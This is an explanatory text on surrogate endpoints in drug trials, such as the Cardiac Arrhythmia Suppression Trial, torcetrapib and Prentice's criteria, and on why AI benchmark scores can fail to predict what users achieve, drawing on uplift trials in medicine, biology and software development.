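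Researchers also have to choose the right groups for reweighting. Suppose two cities have the same mix of ages, half younger and half older, and the drug's effect depends only on age, as above. The true average effect is then 12.5 points in both. In the first city, half the people are good readers, and 80% of good readers are young, compared with 20% of poor readers. The drug's average effect there is 17 points among good readers and 8 among poor readers. The second city has better schools, so 90% of its people of every age are good readers. Reweighting the first city's results by reading ability gives an estimate of 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 8 = 16.1 points for the second city, where the true effect is still 12.5. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the diagram, which shows that the schools affect reading but not the drug's effect.

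Populations can also differ in an intermediate step of a mechanism. Howick and colleagues describe a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that cut severe malnutrition among young children by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often used the food in place of the children's normal meals or gave it to others. The programme had advised mothers, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household.

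Suppose that eating the extra food lowers a child's risk of severe malnutrition by 15 percentage points in either country, and that 80% of children eat it in the first programme but only 20% would in the second. The average benefit would then be 12 points in the first programme and 3 in the second. Planners could discover this from a short pilot that recorded what children ate, without waiting to measure malnutrition. This is an application of Steel's method, and it depends on the same assumption that all of the programme's effect passes through one stage. The real programme in Tamil Nadu also provided health care, vitamin A and treatment for worms, so some of its benefit may have come from something other than the food.

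The same reasoning applies to AI. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott argues that many difficulties in research on large language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. A developer can reweight a benchmark's scores to match users' mix of tasks, but giving coding more weight, for example, will not correct the score if users' coding tasks are harder than the benchmark's.

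### Evidence from human genes

Human genetics provides evidence about a drug's target in people before anyone takes the drug. Some people inherit a variant that weakens the protein a drug would block. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so comparing people with and without the variant can resemble a trial of a weak drug taken from birth. People with inactive variants of the PCSK9 gene have lower LDL cholesterol and less coronary heart disease. Drugs that block the PCSK9 protein later reduced heart attacks in clinical trials.

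*Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (Minikel et al., 2024) compared drug programmes in which human genetic studies linked the drug's target to the disease with programmes that lacked such support. The supported programmes were more likely to progress from the first clinical trials to approval. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, but it depended little on how strongly the variant affected the disease. This is plausible because a variant may alter a protein only slightly while a drug blocks most of it.

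The comparison does not prove that the genetic evidence caused the difference. Diseases with a clear genetic cause may be easier to treat for other reasons, and companies may put more effort into programmes with genetic support. The advantage is also relative, so if genetic support doubled a 10% chance of approval, four out of five supported programmes would still fail.

Genetic evidence can help researchers judge whether changing a target is likely to affect a disease. It is weaker evidence about when treatment must begin, because a variant acts throughout life, while a patient may start a drug after the damage has occurred. It also does not rule out harm from the drug itself. A variant that weakened CD28 could show what happens when T cells receive too little stimulation, but not what happens when an antibody such as TGN1412 activates them all at once. Researchers would still have needed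 a sound test of TGN1412 on human cells and a cautious first dose.

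## Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

A trial in patients avoids differences between species, but it can still mislead if it measures something other than what patients care about. Many trials use a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or cholesterol level, because the outcome that matters takes too long to observe. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from early HER2-positive breast cancer. It takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could therefore finish in about half the time.

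When a treatment changes a surrogate, the outcome it stands in for has to change in a predictable way. A correlation between the two is not enough. People with nicotine-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than other people, but scrubbing off the stains would not protect them, because smoking causes both. The stains are only a prognostic marker, which doctors can use to identify people at risk.

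### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, about 8% to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, and about half of these deaths were sudden. Survivors with frequent ventricular extra beats (contractions that come too early) were at higher risk. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Given both the statistical link and this mechanism, it seemed to cardiologists that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

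The direct evidence was poor. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the heartbeat. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. A pilot study of 500 patients was also too small to show whether the drugs prevented deaths.

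The FDA had already approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening and some symptomatic rhythm disorders. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

The full trial began in 1987. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomisation, every patient tried one or more of encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these patients went on to the randomised comparison of drug and placebo. This design was unusually favourable to the theory, because treatment had already worked on the surrogate in every patient who was randomised.

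In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Later summaries often give slightly higher numbers because they use the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch reports as 63 of 755 and 26 of 743.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
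| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Over an average of ten months, about one extra patient died for every 21 treated. If extra beats were only a harmless sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have affected survival, so the excess deaths mean that the drugs also did harm. Maloney notes that such drugs can cause dangerous rhythms, but deaths from shock after another heart attack also increased, and the investigators could not explain why. The trial may have understated the harm, because any patient killed by a drug during the trial period before randomisation was not included in the comparison.

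Early results for moricizine showed no significant increase in deaths, so the investigators kept testing it. They stopped in 1991. During the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it.

Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence. Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case cannot settle which kind is better. Both accounts are compatible with the trial's main finding, because commercial pressure may explain why doctors accepted a weak argument but does not make it stronger.

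*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's result in heart attack survivors to people with other heart diseases, such as a thickened ventricle. The trial did not include such patients, so it cannot show that flecainide kills them.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was designed to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested it in 15,067 patients, all of whom also took the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. After a year, patients taking torcetrapib had a 72.1% increase in HDL and a 24.9% decrease in LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. But the investigators stopped the trial early because the drug increased the risk of death by 58% (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

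The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports 49 deaths from heart and blood vessel disease with torcetrapib and 35 without it. Deaths from other causes numbered 40 with the drug and 20 without it. More than half of the excess deaths therefore came from conditions that cholesterol would not be expected to predict.

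Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but this does not readily explain the deaths, because patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than the rest. Barter and colleagues found signs that the drug acted on something other than its intended target, but they could not rule out that blocking the target was itself harmful. The trial shows that a drug can raise HDL and lower LDL and still shorten lives. It doesn't prove that raising HDL is useless, since toxicity could have hidden a benefit. Drugs that block PCSK9 also lower LDL, and they prevent heart attacks, so how reliably a fall in LDL indicates a benefit to patients depends on the drug that causes it.

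### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in the same year that the arrhythmia investigators abandoned encainide and flecainide. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually check this with four criteria, which Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, set out as follows:

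1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the true outcome.

The fourth criterion matters most. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, it requires that

*P*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*Y* | *S*)

In other words, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome.

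In a hypothetical example, a cancer drug cuts the relapse rate from 40% to 20%, and researchers use relapse as a surrogate for death.

| | Relapse rate | Deaths among patients who relapse | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Drug that only prevents relapse | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Drug that is also toxic | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |

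The first drug meets the criterion, because patients with the same relapse status have the same risk of death with or without it. The toxic drug has the same effect on relapse but raises patients' risk of death by ten percentage points whether or not they relapse, so more patients die than without treatment. Encainide and flecainide failed the criterion in a similar way. Patients with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death, so if the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, fewer patients would have died.

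The criterion is hard to satisfy even in principle. Prentice considers trials of breast cancer screening that count advanced cancers so that researchers don't have to wait for deaths. The criterion requires that screening make no difference to the risk of dying from breast cancer, both among women without an advanced cancer and among women with one. To meet this requirement in the first group, the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every cancer that might kill. To meet it in the second, the definition has to be narrow enough that early detection no longer helps. A broader definition therefore makes the requirement easier to meet in the first group and harder in the second.

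Prentice also points out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Smoking habits could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the cancer.

Testing the criterion is just as difficult. Researchers usually check whether the treatment still has a significant effect after they adjust for the surrogate, but a non-significant result does not prove that no effect remains, since a small trial can easily miss one. The second criterion requires a significant effect on the true outcome, but once a trial has shown one, nobody needs the surrogate to judge that treatment.

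The adjustment can also introduce bias. Patients who stay free of relapse without a drug may be healthier than those who need the drug to do so. Comparing relapse-free patients in the two groups is then unfair, even though patients were originally assigned to the groups at random.

Laurence Freedman and colleagues tried to replace the pass-or-fail test with the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. It equals 1 − *β*ₛ/*β*, where *β* is the treatment's effect on the outcome and *β*ₛ is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports this calculation for two large ovarian cancer trials, with time to disease progression as the surrogate for survival. The effect was 0.149 before adjustment and −0.051 afterwards, which gives 1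 + 0.051/0.149 = 134%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%. Because a true proportion cannot exceed 100%, the formula does not measure the share of the effect that the surrogate explains.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can do more harm than good even if it improves a surrogate on average and improving the surrogate benefits patients on average. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Toxicity is one cause, but the paradox can occur even when a drug acts only through the surrogate.

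Suppose 100 patients take a drug. In 80 of them, it raises a beneficial surrogate by 1 unit, but they gain nothing from the increase. In the other 20, it lowers the surrogate by 1 unit, and each of them loses 1 point of health.

| | 80 patients | 20 patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on the surrogate | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Effect on health of raising the surrogate by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.2 |
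| Drug's effect on health | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

The drug raises the surrogate by an average of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. Raising everyone's surrogate by 1 would improve average health by 0.2. Multiplying the two averages would give a predicted benefit of 0.12, but the drug reduces average health by 0.2. The calculation fails because the patients whose surrogate rises are not the ones whose health depends on it.

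*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in terms of these three average effects. It warns that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate has been proven to benefit patients on average. This is a stronger warning than the familiar one about correlation and causation, because here the surrogate does cause better health.

Researchers can rule out the paradox under further conditions. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three that are sufficient together:

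- Patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, with or without the treatment.
- For every possible threshold, at least as many treated as untreated patients have a surrogate value above it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do better than untreated ones.

The second condition can detect a problem that the average doesn't show. Suppose 100 patients all start with a surrogate value of 0, and all of them would stay above −0.5 without the drug, but only 80 would with it. The drug fails the second condition even though it raises the average.

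But the check does not always work. Suppose the 80 patients start at 0 and the other 20 at 1, and the drug moves the 80 up to 1 and the 20 down to 0. The drug raises the number of patients with the higher value from 20 to 80, so the second condition holds even though the same 20 patients are harmed. Only the third condition would then reveal the danger, and researchers need data on the outcome the surrogate was supposed to replace to check it.

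Even a treatment with a good average effect can harm some patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes how a treatment can harm some people although it worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome other than through the surrogate, as toxic drugs do. Each patient receives either the treatment or the comparison, so a trial normally cannot identify which people were harmed.

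### Comparing effects across trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues proposed judging a surrogate on many trials at once. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. They then examine whether the first predicts the second. In its simplest form, the model is

effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on surrogate + remainder

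The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that the model explains. If it is 1, researchers could predict a new treatment's effect on survival exactly from its true effect on the surrogate, and if it is 0, knowing that effect would not improve their prediction. The full model also accounts for differences between trials in the surrogate's starting level and for random error within each trial.

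Suppose four invented trials test different drugs that shrink tumours.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patients whose tumours shrink | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Extra months of life, if the surrogate is good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra months of life, if the surrogate is poor | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The trial-level *R*² is 1 for the good surrogate and 0 for the poor one. A low *R*² means that the size of a drug's effect on the surrogate does not predict which drug helps more. The treatments can still be useful, since the drugs prolong life by an average of 2.5 months in both cases.

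Patient-level association measures whether patients with better surrogate values live longer than other patients in the same trial who received the same treatment. A doctor can use it to tell a patient what to expect, but it does not justify approving a drug based on its effect on the surrogate.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues compare two surrogates in breast cancer. Pathological complete response means that the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment contains no invasive cancer. Disease-free survival is the time until a patient relapses or dies.

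| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome it stands for | Survival without relapse or similar events | Overall survival |
| Trials (patients) | 12 (11,955) | 8 (21,480) |
| Patient-level association | 56% lower rate of events in patients with a complete response | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Trial-level *R*² (95% confidence interval) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |

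Patients whose tumours disappeared did much better than the rest, but drugs that made more tumours disappear did not predictably improve long-term results. One reason is that patients with less dangerous cancers may be more likely to lose their tumours and to survive, whichever drug they receive. A drug may also change survival through effects other than the one being measured, as torcetrapib seems to have done.

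Critics of this finding object that the analysis included only 12 trials, with widely differing treatments, and combined several types of breast cancer. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true *R*² is close to zero, but they do not justify some critics' proposal to use the patient-level association instead. The result for disease-free survival also needs some caution, because it leaves out one outlying trial and because disease-free survival counts deaths as well as relapses, which guarantees some agreement with overall survival.

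The available lung cancer trials limit what this method can reveal. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* found a trial-level *R*² of only 0.103 between complete response and overall survival across 12 trials. But response rates differed by at most 10 percentage points between the groups in each trial. With so little variation in the surrogate, even a real relationship would be hard to detect. The same problem arises when a company tests only its highest-scoring compounds in people.

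The method needs many trials, preferably with data on every patient. The ovarian cancer example had only four, so Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues split the two larger trials by treatment centre and analysed 50 units, which added data points but no new drugs. A relationship measured on existing drugs may also not hold for a drug with a new mechanism, for which a surrogate would be especially useful.

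### Accelerated approval

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The agency accepts complete response as such a surrogate in early breast cancer, but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval. Buyse, Saad and colleagues call this position ambiguous, because nobody has shown across trials that a treatment's effect on complete response predicts its effect on long-term outcomes, but they consider it clinically tenable.

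The strongest argument for approving a drug before a survival trial ends is that, if the drug works, some patients will die waiting for it. Patients whose disease has no good treatment also have little to lose by trying it. Critics answer that patients may suffer side effects from a drug that does nothing for them, or decline a better treatment to take it. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so the trial meant to confirm that the drug works may finish late or never.

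Full approval does not always mean that a cancer drug helps patients live longer or feel better, because the confirmatory trial may measure how long tumours take to grow, which can itself be a surrogate. The share of drugs that progress to full approval can therefore overstate the share with a proven benefit. The share with a proven benefit can also understate how many drugs work, because it counts those with unfinished trials as unproven.

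A particularly bitter dispute concerns whether removing plaques of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease can stand in for slowing their mental decline. In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an antibody that removes the plaques, although its two large trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed decline. Its maker later abandoned the drug. The antibodies lecanemab and donanemab also remove plaques, and in large trials they modestly slowed decline.

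By 2025, the argument was mainly about whether patients would notice the effect of these two drugs, rather than whether there was one. Supporters hope that a small delay will grow with longer treatment. Critics doubt that it justifies the cost, the regular infusions and the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The surrogate cannot resolve this disagreement, because a reduction in plaques on a scan does not show how much longer a person will recognise their family. The success of two antibodies also does not establish how much benefit to expect from another drug that removes the same amount of amyloid.

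### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down when governments rely on it to control the economy. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that stops tracking an outcome once someone acts on the measure, including AI benchmark scores that stand in for what users achieve.

How a measure fails depends on how people use it. An insurer who accepted only heart attack survivors with few extra heartbeats would have paid for fewer deaths, because these people were at lower risk. Selecting people this way does not change the relationship between extra beats and death, although the candidates with the best scores usually turn out less exceptional than their scores suggest. Doctors who gave patients encainide to suppress extra beats did change that relationship, because the drug removed the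 warning sign and added a new danger.

A surrogate can also lose its value because doctors use it well. Suppose 90% of breast cancer patients with a complete response survive for five years, compared with 60% of the others. Drug A produces a complete response in 60% of patients and drug B in 40%.

| | Survival with drug A | Survival with drug B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
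| Extra treatment for patients without a complete response | 86% | 84% | 2 points |

In the second row, doctors give the patients whose tumours remain another treatment, which raises their survival from 60% to 80%. Drug A keeps its full advantage in complete responses, but that advantage now makes much less difference to survival. Buyse, Saad and colleagues say such changes in treatment are arguably the most important reason a surrogate that predicts individual outcomes may fail to predict a drug's effect.

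Something similar may have happened in advanced colorectal cancer, where researchers use the time until the disease progresses as a surrogate for survival. In 10 trials with 1,744 patients, from a period when there were few other treatments for patients whose cancer had progressed, the trial-level *R*² was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, from a period with more treatments available, it was 0.46. The first analysis was small, so chance may account for some of the fall, but the confidence intervals (0.88 to 1.00 and 0.24 to 0.68) do not overlap. A validated surrogate can therefore become unreliable as medical care improves, so researchers have to keep measuring survival in some trials.

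## Benchmark scores and what people achieve with AI

When AI developers treat a model's test score as a sign of how much it will help users, they are relying on something like a surrogate endpoint. The score measures how well the model works alone, but a user has to decide what to ask, judge the answer and act on it, and might have done as well with a search engine.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of legal questions correctly, while people who use it answer 60% correctly and similar people without it answer 65%. The model lowers its users' results by 5 points, which nobody could predict from its own score. Comparing people who already use the model with people who don't could also mislead, because those who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving the model to people at random, so the difference in results estimates the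 effect of having it. AI researchers often call these trials "human uplift studies".

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in a trial's control group may use AI without permission, and that a developer may update the model during the trial. It recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, users and tasks, not about AI in general.

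### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

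The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
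| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was no worse at choosing a course of action and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that nearly half of its answers included one.

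The first three rows show where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

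More information was lost after the model had given a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this loss because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer, which favours the models' longer lists.

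Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a scenario's questions were largely unrelated to how well participants using them did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Noise may partly explain the weak relationship, because some scenarios had few matching questions (only six for tinnitus). The trial also included only three models, too few to show whether exam scores would help a developer pick the best model for patients.

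Simulated patients were little better at predicting people's results. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its results in each scenario only weakly predicted which action people chose and did not predict which conditions they named.

The trial is a proxy too. Its participants were not ill, and people with a real headache may describe it more fully or may panic. The result is also limited to common illnesses, for which a search engine works fairly well.

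### Novices in a laboratory

A similar question arises about misuse, because AI might give an untrained person dangerous skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most tests of this kind are done in writing.

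Models help novices on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without a model scored about the same. Novices with a model often did about as well as the model alone, or better.

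*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help extends to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

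Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on so rare an outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

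People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model's assumptions) from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The group with AI access was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps,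 but these are not 21 independent results, because the people who pass an early step are the same ones who can reach the next, and an early lead tends to persist.

The trial therefore does not establish whether the models helped novices, but it is evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase in success on a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because they tested models from mid-2025 and did not connect them to specialized biology tools.

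Written tests may overstate how much AI models help because they leave out manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for others, a mistake that a novice may not notice. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

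### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial of this kind by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one.

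Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found large savings, including 56% when programmers built a very simple web server. Tasks like that need little knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably included many similar tasks.

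That result applies to tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published the results in February 2026. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include no effect.

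METR considers these estimates of how much time AI saves developers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join the trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI would save a developer 10% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four others of the same length. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial measures 10%. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

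METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. This is plausible, but it relies more on interviews and the argument about missing tasks than on the measured times. Surveys are a poor substitute for measured times. Respondents to a May survey (METR, 2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

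### Code that passes the tests

A benchmark can also overstate a model's usefulness when its scoring rule is looser than the standard people apply at work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model succeeds if its fix for a reported problem in real open-source software passes automated tests. Maintainers of such software also consider whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions when they decide which changes to accept.

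For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so their decisions depended partly on taste or chance.

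| | AI patches, average of five models | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the automated tests | 56% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 21% | 68% |

Maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches. After adjusting for the human rate, METR puts the average gap between test score and acceptance at 24 percentage points. Some rejected patches had poor style. Others passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke something else.

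Human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, but each model had only one attempt, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The reviewers covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study shows that a score of 60% on this benchmark did not mean that a model could resolve 60% of such problems to the maintainers' satisfaction.

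### From code to released software

Even accepted code is only an intermediate outcome. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It studied three generations of AI tools, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work unsupervised. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

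| Measure | Multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces the researchers also examined, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

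Their explanation is that people still have to do the later stages. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of review and other work. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the release takes 68 hours, and the team can produce 47% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 67% more. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching amount of human work.

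The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, and checked that their method did not produce the same effects for tools without AI. These precautions reduce the problem but cannot rule out that adopters had other reasons to write more code. The study also has little information on quality and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. But every row in the table covers the same developers, so a busy period alone would not readily explain why lines of code rose so much more than releases.

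### Slow trials and fast models

AI developers can reply that trials are too slow and too small to guide decisions about current models. The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024 and appeared in a journal in February 2026, by which time developers had released much better models. Developers can score a new model on a benchmark within days. Trials are also becoming harder to run, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI.

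The objection is strong against applying an old trial's numbers to a new model. AI may no longer slow experienced programmers by 19%, for example. The objection is weaker against a trial's findings about causes. In the medical trial, the models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most about five points. Most of the room for improvement was in getting the symptoms from the patient and conveying the answer. Newer models may well be better at both, but an exam that supplies all the symptoms and asks for one answer doesn't measure either skill. Bean, Payne and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users.

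Larger samples would make trials even slower. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants to keep the standard 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

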